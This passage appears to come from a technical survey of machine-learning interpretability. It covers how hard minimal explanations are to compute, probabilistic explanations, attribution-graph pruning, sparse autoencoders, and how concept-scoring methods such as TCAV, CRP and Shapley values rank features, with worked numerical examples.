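| Find the fewest features whose change alters the prediction | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Check whether a given set guarantees the prediction | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | coNP-complete |
| Find a minimum-size abductive explanation | Polynomial time | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Count the ways to fill in the other features that give a positive prediction | #P-complete | Polynomial time | #P-complete |

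Every entry in the table other than "polynomial time" means that no fast algorithm is known. NP-complete problems are the hardest of those whose solutions can be checked quickly, and coNP-complete problems are the hardest of those whose counterexamples can be checked quickly. Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems would probably stay hard even if a machine could solve any NP problem instantly. #P-complete problems involve counting solutions, which researchers believe is harder still.

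Finding a minimum-size abductive explanation can take exponential time even for decision trees, which people often consider the easiest models to read. A prediction changes only if the case reaches a leaf with a different label, so a program can go through those leaves one at a time, note which features would have to change to reach each one, and discard any set that contains another. *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* (2021) shows that this gives all the minimal change sets in polynomial time. The slow step is finding a smallest set of features that shares at least one feature with each of them. If any subset-minimal explanation will do, dropping features one at a time takes only polynomial time.

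Checking whether a set of features guarantees a neural network's prediction is hard, because the program has to show that no combination of values for the other features would change the prediction. To find the smallest such set, the program also has to search over possible sets. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) reviews these results and reports similar difficulty for models that combine many trees.

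All these results describe the worst case. An individual network or tree may be much easier to explain, just as MINABRO's integer programs were easier to solve than the theory might suggest.

### Accepting a high probability

These explanations can be long partly because a guarantee has to cover every combination of values, including ones that no applicant or photograph would have. In a probabilistic explanation, some features are fixed, the others are drawn at random, and the prediction only has to stay the same with a probability of at least δ, which the designer chooses. Setting δ to 1 restores the full guarantee when the features have a finite number of possible values.

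If the explanation for the applicant with (1, 1, 1, 1) includes only payment history, the other three features can take eight combinations of values, and the bank approves the loan in six of them. If each omitted feature is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the probability of approval is 75%. A designer who accepts that probability can give one reason instead of two.

Subercaseaux, Arenas and Meel (2025), in *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models*, give a more dramatic example. A model has 1,000 features that are each 0 or 1. The first has a weight of 1,000 and the rest have a weight of 1 each. The model gives a positive prediction if the weighted total is at least 1,250. When every feature is 1, a guarantee needs the first feature and any 250 of the others, so the smallest explanation has 251 features. But if the other 999 are random, about half of them will be 1, far more than the 250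 needed. Fixing only the first feature at 1 therefore gives a positive prediction with a probability above 0.999999.

The probability depends on how the designer draws the omitted features. In the loan example, if those features were drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, payment history alone would be enough about 81% of the time instead of 75%. Real features also tend to vary together. If one case in ten had a 0 for all 999 minor features in the larger example, the one-feature explanation would hold at most 90% of the time. Anyone who gives a probability with an explanation therefore needs to state the population it refers to.

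Adding a feature to a set that guarantees a prediction can't break the guarantee, which makes such sets easier to compute. Probabilistic explanations lack this property, because adding a feature can lower the probability that the prediction holds. Suppose an applicant has the values (1, 1, 1, 0). If only her income is fixed and the other features are random zeros and ones as before, she is still approved with a probability of 62.5%. Also fixing x₄ at 0 lowers this to 50%, because her short time at the address counts against her.

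Removing features one at a time may therefore stop too early, when no single feature can be removed but two could be removed together. Bassan and colleagues report that earlier work proved that finding even a subset-minimal probabilistic explanation is NP-hard for decision trees, although the equivalent task with a full guarantee is easy.

Linear models are again easier, at least when every omitted feature is an independent coin flip. Subercaseaux and colleagues prove that sorting the features by how much they support the prediction still gives the right order, so the program only has to decide where to cut the list. Computing the exact probability that the prediction holds at each possible cut is #P-hard, but the program can estimate it from random samples. Sampling may give the wrong answer when the true probability is very close to δ. To make this unlikely, the program first moves δ by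 a small random amount, so the user might get an explanation that holds 94.9997% of the time instead of 95%.

The running time is polynomial, but Subercaseaux and colleagues say that handling 500 features already takes a lot of computation with a tolerance of 0.1 and a 1% chance of failure. Their proof that sorting works also doesn't extend to features with different probabilities of being 1, and most real features differ in this way.

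A small change in δ can greatly change the length of the shortest explanation. In the example with 1,000 features, raising δ from 0.999999 to 1 adds 250 features. Subercaseaux and colleagues prove that similar jumps can occur at any value of δ. A designer would do better to compute the shortest explanation for several values of δ than to choose 0.95 in advance, since a slightly lower value might remove most of the features.

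The problem is harder for neural networks and combinations of trees. Bassan and colleagues prove that, unless every NP problem can be solved in polynomial time, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a probabilistic explanation for a single prediction that is within a fixed factor of the smallest possible size. Finding one set of features that is sufficient on average across a dataset is easier. Adding a feature never lowers that average, so a program can drop features one at a time and reach a subset-minimal answer in polynomial time. This would give the bank a list of the features that generally determine its decisions, but a particular applicant's result might depend on others.

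## Shortening explanations of large neural networks

Guaranteed explanations can be too long to read even for a linear model, and checking a guarantee is infeasible for networks with billions of weights. Researchers therefore limit the explanation's length, then measure how much of the network's behavior it fails to reproduce.

### Describing an image in a few words

CLIP is a model that turns images and texts into lists of numbers, called embeddings, so that a photograph and a fitting caption get similar lists. Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)*, rewrite an image's embedding as a weighted sum of the embeddings of a few words. Their vocabulary has 15,000 concepts, made up of the 10,000 most common single words and 5,000 most common two-word phrases in a large set of image captions, without near-duplicates. For an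 image with embedding z and a vocabulary C, the ideal is to choose weights w that:

minimize ‖w‖₀ subject to cos(z, Cw) ≥ 1 − ε

Here ‖w‖₀ is the number of nonzero weights, and the cosine is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. The weights cannot be negative, and the designer sets the tolerance ε. As with a minimum-size abductive explanation, the aim is to use as few items as possible, but the condition is approximate similarity rather than a guarantee of the prediction.

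There are more than 10³⁵ ways to choose ten concepts from 15,000, so Bhalla and colleagues solve an easier problem:

minimize ‖Cw − z‖² + 2λ‖w‖₁

The second term, λ‖w‖₁, penalizes the sum of the weights and can make some of them exactly zero. This is easiest to see when the concepts are unrelated to each other, because the best weight for each concept is then its similarity to the image minus λ, or zero if that would be negative. Suppose a photograph has similarities of 0.5 to "teapot", 0.4 to "kitchen" and 0.2 to "steam". With λ = 0.25, the weights are 0.25, 0.15 and 0. With λ = 0.45, only "teapot" has a nonzero weight, 0.05. A larger λ shortens the list, but it also shrinks the weights that remain.

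Bhalla and colleagues set λ to get 5 to 20 concepts per image. Image classification accuracy with the rewritten embeddings stayed close to accuracy with the originals. But the rewritten embeddings were often no more similar to the originals than ones built from a vocabulary of random vectors. They think the missing part is mostly "noise" that has nothing to do with an image's meaning. Some of it, though, was meaning that the vocabulary couldn't express. Many ImageNet classes are species, such as the red-breasted merganser, and adding the class names to the vocabulary raised accuracy significantly.

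They ruled out negative weights because negative concepts often refer to things that aren't in the image, and most concepts, such as "tiger", have no clear opposite. This makes the lists easier to read, but they can't include the absence of a concept. For example, a missing spout may be the best answer to why a photograph doesn't show a teapot.

To test whether the labels fit, Bhalla and colleagues set the weights for "glasses" and "eyewear" to zero in celebrity portraits. Accuracy at detecting glasses fell from 0.88 to 0.69, while accuracy at classifying gender fell only from 0.97 to 0.96. They changed the rewritten embedding, so the result supports the labels there but is weaker evidence about the original embedding.

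### Limiting the concepts a classifier can use

A concept bottleneck model first scores an image on a list of concepts, then predicts the class from a weighted sum of those scores. The explanation is part of the model, but it is long if each class uses hundreds of concepts. *VLG-CBM* (2024) therefore introduced the Number of Effective Concepts (NEC), which is the number of nonzero weights between concepts and classes, divided by the number of classes.

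A low NEC also makes it harder for a model to be accurate with meaningless concepts. With enough concepts, a bottleneck model can classify images well even if the concepts are random, because many meaningless measurements can together identify a class. *VLG-CBM* found that accuracy with random concepts dropped quickly as NEC fell. Accuracy at a low NEC is therefore better evidence that a model's concepts carry useful information. Accuracy figures are only comparable at the same NEC, and papers choose different values. For example, *Flexible Concept Bottleneck Model* (2025) compares models at about 30 concepts per class.

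NEC counts the concepts that a class can draw on, but a particular photograph may not show all of them. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) instead multiplies each weight by the concept's score in the image, then counts how many concepts it takes to cover a chosen share of the decision. The table compares the total vocabulary under the two kinds of limit:

| Dataset | Five weights per class on average | Five concepts on average for 95% of each decision |
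|---|---|---|
| CUB (birds) | 253 | 271 |
| ISIC2018 (skin lesions) | 29 | 47 |
| ImageNet | 2,343 | 2,572 |

The second limit lets the model use more concepts overall without lengthening its typical explanation, but the explanation omits up to 5% of each decision.

### Sparse autoencoders and large dictionaries

Unlike SpLiCE, which needs a vocabulary in advance, a sparse autoencoder learns its own vocabulary of features. *Position* (2025) describes a standard version that minimizes the error in reconstructing a network's activity plus a penalty on the sum of the feature strengths, much as SpLiCE does. Another version, TopK, keeps the k strongest features and sets the rest to zero, so the designer controls exactly how many are kept. The features come without names, so a person or another program has to label each one from the inputs that activate it.

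A larger dictionary tends to split general features into narrow ones, and naming each active feature takes more information. Ayonrinde and colleagues mention a case with dozens of features for the letter "P" in different contexts. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) wrote twelve prompts that the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during". No single feature was active for all twelve. Each prompt may need only one or two "during" features, but a reader has to learn how each feature differs from the others to understand them.

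Grouping related features can shorten an explanation. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) arranges the dictionary of a vision model in blocks of features that switch on together. For example, stating which 8 of 4,000 separate features are active takes about 80 bits. If the features come in blocks of four, stating which two of the 1,000 blocks are active takes about 19 bits. In the paper's own comparison, descriptions were shortest with two to four features per block.

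A list of active features also grows with the text. The GPT-2 autoencoder from the earlier example has about 65 active features per token, so a passage of 100 tokens produces about 6,500 activations at one layer. Many of them may have little effect on the next word the model predicts.

### Pruning a graph of the computation

Ameisen and colleagues trace how features affect each other to find the ones that matter for a particular output. A language model processes text in layers, each of which usually has an attention step, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately. A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder but learns to predict an MLP's output from the MLP's input. Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder, whose features can also contribute to the MLP outputs of later layers.

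For each prompt, they build an attribution graph. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the possible next tokens, and "error nodes" for whatever the transcoder fails to reproduce. Its edges state how much one node directly adds to another. A short prompt can produce millions of edges, so a program prunes the graph:

1. Ignore the signs of the edges, and scale the edges into each node so that they add up to 1.
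2. For each node, multiply the edges along every path to the output and add up the results. This is the node's influence.
3. Sort the nodes by influence and keep the top ones that together account for about 80% of the total.
4. Score each remaining edge by its size times the influence of the node it leads to, and keep the top edges that account for about 98% of the total.

Suppose a model completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball". In an invented graph that omits the tokens, the output gets 0.6 of its input from a "basketball" feature and 0.4 from a "say a sport" feature. The "basketball" feature gets 0.7 of its input from "Michael Jordan", 0.2 from "celebrity" and 0.1 from an error node. The "say a sport" feature gets 0.75 from "sport" and 0.25 from "plays".

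| Node | Calculation | Influence | Cumulative share |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Basketball" | 0.6 | 0.60 | 30% |
| "Michael Jordan" | 0.6 × 0.7 | 0.42 | 51% |
| "Say a sport" | 0.4 | 0.40 | 71% |
| "Sport" | 0.4 × 0.75 | 0.30 | 86% |
| "Celebrity" | 0.6 × 0.2 | 0.12 | 92% |
| "Plays" | 0.4 × 0.25 | 0.10 | 97% |
| Error node | 0.6 × 0.1 | 0.06 | 100% |

"Michael Jordan" ranks above "say a sport" even though it affects the output only through another feature. With a threshold of 80%, the program keeps the first four nodes. The next table shows the results at other thresholds. Its last column gives the share of the output that can still be traced to the prompt through the remaining nodes.

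| Threshold | Nodes kept | Traced to the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 6 | 94% |
| 0.90 | 5 | 84% |
| 0.80 | 4 | 72% |
| 0.70 | 3 | 42% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.80 to 0.70 removes only "sport", but "say a sport" then has no cause in the graph. (These counts use the smallest set that reaches the threshold, as *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) does. Ameisen and colleagues' pseudocode stops just short of it, which would leave three nodes at 0.80. The difference matters less in a large graph.)

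Ameisen and colleagues give figures for a prompt in which the model completes an acronym. They measure completeness, roughly the share of the important nodes' input that comes from nodes still in the graph. Input from error nodes or pruned nodes lowers it.

| Threshold | Nodes kept | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

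Reducing the number of nodes from 236 to 55 lowers completeness by 0.17. Removing another 28 lowers it by 0.12, which is more than four times as much per node. Ameisen and colleagues call their choice of thresholds arbitrary, but 80% and 98% have become the usual settings. They are the defaults in the open-source tool that *Attribution graphs and circuit tracing for language model interpretability* documents, and *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* uses them too. As with probabilistic explanations, it would be better to report the size at several thresholds.

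The default settings typically leave about a tenth of the nodes and one in 500 edges, but the graph may still be too large to read. *DifFRACT* (2026) applied the same percentage settings to an image generator. For features that process the image, the median graph shrank from 272,805 edges to 16,297 and still had 310 nodes.

People do the rest of the shortening by hand. In one prompt, three features respond to the word "digital" in different cases and contexts. Ameisen and colleagues combine them into a "supernode" because only the word's initial "D" matters for the acronym. They tried automatic clustering, but no method produced all the groups they needed. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) also relies on human experts to derive the final circuit from the graph.

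The resulting diagrams are much shorter, but Ameisen and colleagues deliberately don't measure how much of the behavior the diagrams account for, so the version most people read has no faithfulness score. The diagrams often omit necessary but "boring" features, such as one that recognizes a math problem, much as people leave background conditions out of an explanation.

### Does the graph explain the original model?

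Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) object in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* that circuits of this kind "may reflect the chosen abstractions" as well as the model's real mechanisms. The graph describes a substitute model, and it is short partly because of the substitution. When Ameisen and colleagues asked a model to complete "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph with a separate transcoder for each layer contained a chain of seven "Copenhagen" features. The cross-layer transcoder merged them into features in the first layer. The merged graph is easier to read, but it hides any step-by-step buildup of the signal in the original model.

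The graphs also treat attention as fixed, so they don't explain why the model attended to one token rather than another. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku when the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph attributes the answer "B" to a feature that marks text following "(b)". This explanation is short, but it doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct.

One response is to report what the substitute fails to reproduce. Ameisen and colleagues' largest transcoder for Haiku has 30 million features, with an average of 235 active per token, and a reconstruction error of 21.7%. More recently, *Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a transcoder for Qwen3-8B-Base, an open model with 36 layers. It uses 360 features per token and leaves 27.07% of the variation in the MLP outputs unexplained. The layers compete for this shared budget. Layer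 16, which is hard to reconstruct, got about 14 features on average, and the last layer got about one. Using exactly ten features in every layer left 27.64% unexplained.

An average can hide where an explanation is incomplete. When Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a disguised request for malware, nearly all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes, so the graph couldn't explain what triggered the refusal. A small graph may also reproduce only part of the output. *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs* (Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues, 2026) searched for the part of a language model that best approximates the model's full output at a given size. A small part, mostly from early layers, was enough to reproduce the head of the output distribution, which contains the most likely next tokens.

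Another response is to change features in the original model and check whether the effects match the graph. For the sum 36 + 59, Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a number ending in 6. The model answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had kept the approximate size of the sum but added 9 to itself for the last digit. But when they suppressed the features for a number ending in 9, it answered 91, not the 92 that the same logic predicts. Across 20 prompts, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature.

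These tests support the broad outline of a graph better than its individual edges. Ameisen and colleagues often had to push features to negative values to get a clear effect, and they typically chose the range of layers where the effect was largest. They also kept attention fixed, so the tests can't detect what the graph misses about attention. One layer after a change, the substitute model responded similarly to the original, but the differences grew over later layers.

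The substitute may be unnecessary in some places. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) examined graphs from nine open-source transcoders and found that many of their features closely match single neurons in the original model. In late layers, the share of such features reached at least 40% for eight of the transcoders and about 38% for the ninth.

### Training models to have shorter explanations

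Gao and colleagues at OpenAI avoid the substitute by training a simpler model. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, so each neuron has few connections to trace.

They tested the models on 20 simple tasks in Python code, such as choosing the quotation mark to close a string. For each task, a program searched for the smallest circuit that achieved a loss of 0.15, replacing the activity of each node outside the circuit with its average. (With the usual loss function, 0.15 corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%.) Using the same loss for every circuit allows a fair comparison of size. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary "dense" model about as good at predicting code.

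The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another records whether it is single or double. An attention head then uses the first neuron's signal to find the mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string. Gao and colleagues also removed the circuits' nodes and left the rest of the network intact. This severely impaired performance, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

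Another circuit let the researchers predict a mistake they hadn't seen. The model calculates how many brackets should close a list by averaging a signal for open brackets over the preceding text, so a long list should dilute the signal and make the model close too few brackets. The full model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability.

Even these circuits each took a researcher about a day, including the time spent manually removing unnecessary nodes. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues don't expect them to match the most capable models. A version of the earlier objection therefore applies, because the circuit explains a model that few people would use. To link a sparse model to a dense one, Gao and colleagues trained "bridges" that translate activity between the two. When they changed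 the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change, the dense model became much more likely to produce the other type. They describe these results as preliminary.

Later work has looked at larger models and at individual weights. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) uses models with about 416 million weights, ranging from fully dense models to ones in which 90% of the weights are zero. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights make sense on their own, a far larger fraction than in dense models.

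Removing weights after training doesn't have the same benefit. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) pruned trained vision models. In one of them, DeiT-B, the circuits had 3.1 to 8.7 times fewer weights after pruning but more nodes on average. The increase in nodes was statistically clear in only two of four comparisons.

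## How concepts are scored and put in order

Most ways of shortening an explanation begin by sorting its possible parts by a score. The greedy method for linear models sorts features by guaranteed gain, and the program that prunes an attribution graph sorts nodes by influence. Lécué and Wu took their scores from training examples and an ontology, but the scores below all come from the model.

### Sensitivity to a concept

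An image classifier has no input called "spout", so a program first has to find something inside the network that corresponds to one. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced a method called TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), which works like this:

1. Collect a few dozen images of things with spouts, and some random images.
2. Run both sets through the network and record the activity at one layer.
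3. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets of recordings. The direction perpendicular to its boundary, v, is the concept activation vector for "spout".
4. For each teapot image x, compute how fast the network's teapot score h would rise if the layer's activity f(x) moved slightly in that direction: S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v
5. Report the share of teapot images for which S(x) is above zero.

The last step uses only the sign of S(x), so the TCAV score measures how often a concept raises the class score, not by how much. A concept that raises the teapot score by a tiny amount in every image gets 1.0, while one that raises it a lot in nine images out of ten gets 0.9. Kim and colleagues note that one could also use the size of S(x), and *CEBaB* (2022), a benchmark for explanations of language models, does this when it tests TCAV.

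S(x) measures how the prediction would change if the image had slightly more of the concept, whether or not the image has any now. A prediction can therefore be sensitive to a concept that didn't contribute to it. For example, the prediction for a teapot without a spout can be highly sensitive to "spout", even though a spout can't be the reason for the label.

### Erasing a concept

A more direct approach is to remove the concept and see what happens. If v has a length of 1, the simplest form of concept erasure subtracts the part of the layer's activity a that lies along v, then compares the two outputs:

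a′ = a − (a · v)v

effect of the concept = h(a) − h(a′)

Erasing a concept can give a very different result from measuring sensitivity. Suppose the teapot score rises from 0.2 to 0.9 as the signal for "spout" goes from 0 to 2, then stays at 0.9 at any higher signal. For an image with a signal of 5, a slightly stronger spout makes no difference, so the sensitivity is zero, but erasing the spout lowers the score by 0.7. For this reason, *Robust Semantic Interpretability* (2021) makes a related change to TCAV. It shifts the network's activity by a definite amount and measures the result, instead of using the slope at a single point as TCAV does.

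Erasure can underrate concepts that can substitute for each other. If either a spout or a lid is enough for the label "teapot", erasing only one has no effect, so both get a score of zero.

### Relevance passed backwards

Concept Relevance Propagation (CRP) divides the output among the concepts instead. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, start from the score for the predicted class and pass it back through the network one layer at a time. Each unit j shares out its relevance R_j among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed:

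relevance passed from j to i = (z_ij / z_j) × R_j

Here z_ij is the activity of input i multiplied by the weight of its connection to j, and z_j is the sum of these contributions. Suppose a network's teapot score is 10. Its "spout" channel has an activity of 3 and a weight of 2, and its "handle" channel has an activity of 4 and a weight of 1. The spout channel gets a relevance of 6 and the handle channel gets 4, even though the handle channel is more active.

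To see where in the image the spout's relevance comes from, the program blocks the handle channel and passes only the spout's 6 down to the pixels. No relevance is lost on the way, so the pixels' relevance also adds up to 6. In one of Achtibat and colleagues' examples, an ordinary heat map for a northern flicker, a kind of bird, mostly highlighted the head, but CRP ranked the dotted texture of the plumage first.

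The method treats each channel as one concept, which Achtibat and colleagues describe as a simplification. It therefore ranks channels, and the researchers named the bird's concepts based on their own interpretation of example images.

### Shapley values

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a payoff among players who cooperated. To apply it to a model, someone has to choose a function v(S) that gives the value of knowing the features in the set S. The program then adds the n features one at a time, in every possible order, and records how much each one raises the value when it arrives:

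φ_j = (1/n!) × the sum, over all orders, of v(features before j, and j) − v(features before j)

The popular tool SHAP sets v(S) to the model's average output when the features in S keep their actual values and the rest vary. In *From SHAP Scores to Feature Importance Scores*, Létoffé, Huang and colleagues (2024) argue that this choice can rank features misleadingly. They compare an explanation to a vote, in which a set of features "wins" if it guarantees the prediction. They therefore set v(S) to 1 if S wins and 0 otherwise, so a feature gets credit only when adding it to a set makes the prediction guaranteed.

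### One prediction, several orders

The bank from the earlier example scores payment history, income, savings and address as 4x₁ + 3x₂ + 2x₃ + x₄ − 6, and the applicant has a 1 on all four. Here is how different rules score the features:

| Scoring rule | Payment history | Income | Savings | Address |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Share of approved applicants for whom a small increase raises the score | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
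| Change in the decision when the feature drops to 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley value for guaranteeing approval | 5/12 | 3/12 | 3/12 | 1/12 |
| Share of abductive explanations that contain the feature | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

The second row shows the scores TCAV would give if each feature were a concept. All the weights are positive, so all the features tie at 1. The third row applies erasure to the decision. The applicant is 4 points above the threshold and no single feature contributes more than that, so removing any one of them leaves the decision unchanged and they all tie at 0. Measuring the change in the score instead would produce the same order as the first row.

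For the fourth row, the features can be added in 24 orders. If the order is address, income, savings, payment history, the worst possible score starts at −6 and rises to −5, −2 and then 0, so savings completes the guarantee. Payment history completes it in ten of the 24 orders, income and savings in six each, and address in two. Income and savings tie because whenever adding income would complete the guarantee, adding savings instead would too.

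In the last row, payment history joins income and savings in the tie, because each appears in two of the three abductive explanations, {x₁, x₂}, {x₁, x₃} and {x₂, x₃, x₄}. This rule ignores the size of the explanations. Payment history appears only in sets of two, while income and savings each appear once in a set of three.

*Axiomatic Aggregations of Abductive Explanations* (Biradar, Izza and colleagues, 2023) shows that counting the explanations that contain each feature can rank features poorly. In its example, a bank approves anyone who is over 20 and wants the money for education, anyone with a credit score above 700, and anyone with more than $50,000 in the bank. An applicant who meets all these conditions has three abductive explanations: age and purpose together, credit score alone, and balance alone. Each feature is in exactly one explanation, so all four tie, although a good credit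 score is enough by itself and age isn't. The Shapley value, which here measures each feature's contribution to guaranteeing approval, is 5/12 for credit score and 1/12 for age.

Two alternatives account for set size. The Deegan-Packel index gives each feature 1/|S| for every abductive explanation S it belongs to, and the Responsibility index gives it 1/|S| for only the smallest such set. For the first bank, Deegan-Packel gives payment history 1, income and savings 5/6 each, and address 1/3, which is the same order as the Shapley value. Responsibility gives payment history, income and savings 1/2 each, so they tie again. Létoffé and colleagues object that Responsibility can rank a feature that appears in one set of two features above a feature that appears in many sets of three.

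Biradar and colleagues prove that each of these indices is the only one with a particular set of formal properties, but a designer still has to decide which properties matter. To produce a short list of reasons, I would start with the Shapley value for guaranteeing the prediction, or Deegan-Packel if the program has already listed the abductive explanations. Neither would suit an engineer who wants to know everything that moved the score, because both would give zero to the fifth feature from the earlier example, which raised the applicant's score but was in no abductive explanation.

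### The baseline as a hidden foil

Even with the scoring rule fixed, the order depends on what the applicant is compared with. For a linear model, the Shapley value of a feature's contribution to the score is its weight multiplied by the difference between the applicant's value and the average. Suppose the bank's average applicant has 0.9 for payment history, 0.5 for income, 0.2 for savings and 0.1 for address:

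| Compared with | Payment history | Income | Savings | Address |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An applicant with 0 on everything | 4.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| The average applicant | 0.4 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 0.9 |

Payment history falls from first to last because nearly everyone who applies has a good one, and the difference condition excludes what the applicant shares with the foil. Both rows are correct, but they answer different contrastive questions. If a tool prints only "1. Savings, 2. Income", users can't tell which question it used.

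### Do more relevant concepts give shorter explanations?

A study of teapots and vases combined a relevance ranking with an explicit foil. Kaidashova, Finzel and Schmid (2025), in *Toward Simple and Robust Contrastive Explanations for Image Classification*, took VGG16, an image classifier trained on the large ImageNet collection, and trained it further on 622 images of teapots and 636 of vases. They then explained its correct predictions on separate test images:

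1. Compute an embedding of the image, using the part of the network that extracts visual features.
2. Find the image of the other class with the most similar embedding (by cosine similarity) and use it as the foil.
3. Use CRP to score the 512 channels of one layer for both images, and sort them by relevance.
4. Remove the concepts that both images have, and list the rest.

The resulting explanation is that the model predicted "teapot" instead of "vase" because the image contains certain concepts and lacks others. A person or a program can optionally name the channels afterwards.

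Kaidashova and colleagues then divided the sorted concepts into four ranges, each holding a quarter of the total relevance, and counted the concepts left in each range after the subtraction. They did this for 615 teapots and 328 vases:

| Range | Median number of concepts | Middle half of the explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Very strong (first quarter of relevance) | about 17 | 14 to 21 |
| Strong (second quarter) | about 40 | 35 to 45 |
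| Low (third quarter) | about 78 | 70 to 85 |
| Very low (last quarter) | about 100 | 90 to 110 |

The differences were statistically significant (F = 354.41, p < 0.001). Kaidashova and colleagues concluded that highly relevant concepts lead to shorter explanations, and suggested that this is because they distinguish the classes better.

I don't think the result supports this, because the way they defined the ranges almost guarantees it. Suppose ten concepts have these percentages of the total relevance, with a bar at the end of each quarter:

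25 | 13, 12 | 9, 8, 8 | 7, 6, 6, 6

The quarters contain one, two, three and four concepts. The count rises like this in any list sorted from large to small, even a list of random numbers, because it takes fewer large shares than small ones to make up 25%. The subtraction could in principle reverse the pattern if the two images had many more of their minor concepts in common, but readers should expect the pattern before seeing any teapot images.

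A fairer test would compare how many concepts remain after the subtraction in ranges of equal size, such as the top 50 channels and the next 50. If relevant concepts distinguish the classes better, more of the top 50 should remain, which would make the explanation longer.

In the median case, a user would have to read about 17 concepts to cover just the first quarter of the relevance. A person might explain the same choice with a single concept, such as "it has a spout".

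### Rotated and noisy teapots

Kaidashova and colleagues also tested whether explanations keep their length when the image changes slightly. They turned the images upside down, rotated them by 10 degrees, or added random noise, then compared the lengths before and after. The table gives the p-values from their tests. A low value means the average length changed by more than chance would easily explain.

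| Range | 180° rotation | 10° rotation | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very strong | 0.078 | < 0.001 | < 0.001 |
| Strong | 0.056 | < 0.001 | < 0.001 |
| Low | 0.084 | 0.018 | < 0.001 |
| Very low | < 0.001 | 0.740 | < 0.001 |

Turning a teapot upside down apparently affected explanation length less than tilting it. Noise had the clearest effect, but the paper is inconsistent about the direction. According to the results section, explanations of noisy images were consistently shorter. According to the discussion, they were longer because the model had lost its focus on a few distinctive concepts. The signs of the test statistics don't resolve this, because they match the written descriptions in some cases but not in others. A smaller inconsistency concerns the 10-degree rotation. The results section describes the change in the very strong range as not significant, but the results table gives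 a p-value of 0.0000.

Length is a weak test of robustness, because all 17 concepts in an explanation could change while its length stayed the same. Kaidashova and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't examine which concepts changed.

### Correlated concepts

Suppose every bank applicant's income equals their savings on the 0-to-1 scale. The bank could then replace 3x₂ + 2x₃ with 5x₂ and make the same decision about every applicant. Savings has a weight of 2 in the first model and 0 in the second. Each ranking describes its own model accurately, but we can't tell from the applications which one is right about the world.

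Tests that remove a feature handle this situation in different ways. One common test retrains the model without income. The accuracy doesn't change because the model uses savings instead, so income looks unimportant. Savings looks unimportant too when it is the feature removed. Another test shuffles the incomes among applicants, which creates applicants with a high income and no savings. The training data contains no such people, so the model's mistakes on them may not mean much.

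Concept vectors have the same problem. If most spouts in the example images come with handles, the vector for "spout" will partly point towards handles. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) calls such vectors entangled, and adds that a concept's vectors can be inconsistent between layers and can depend on where in the image the concept appears. Kim and colleagues offer a partial remedy for related concepts. An analyst can train the vector on spouts against handles, instead of against random images as in the standard method. This compares the two more cleanly, but it measures only which concept counts more towards the prediction, not how important either is on its own.

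The vector can be wrong even when only one concept is involved. TCAV uses the direction that best separates two sets of images, which may differ from the direction in which the concept changes the network's activity. In an example with a known concept direction, *Navigating Neural Space* (2022) found that the usual kind of vector diverged significantly from that direction, while an alternative method recovered it. It warns that TCAV scores computed from the usual vectors may be arbitrary.

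### When explanation methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation tools at work for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, the first systematic study of how often rankings conflict. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. Most cared about which features ranked highest, typically the top five to ten, and 18 paid close attention to their order.

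Krishna and colleagues derived six measures of agreement from the interviews. Feature agreement is the share of the top k features that two methods have in common. Rank agreement counts a shared feature only if both methods put it in the same position. For example, the lists "payment history, income, savings" and "income, payment history, address" have a feature agreement of 2/3 and a rank agreement of 0. The other four measures compare whether features count for or against the prediction, or compare the order of features the user has chosen.

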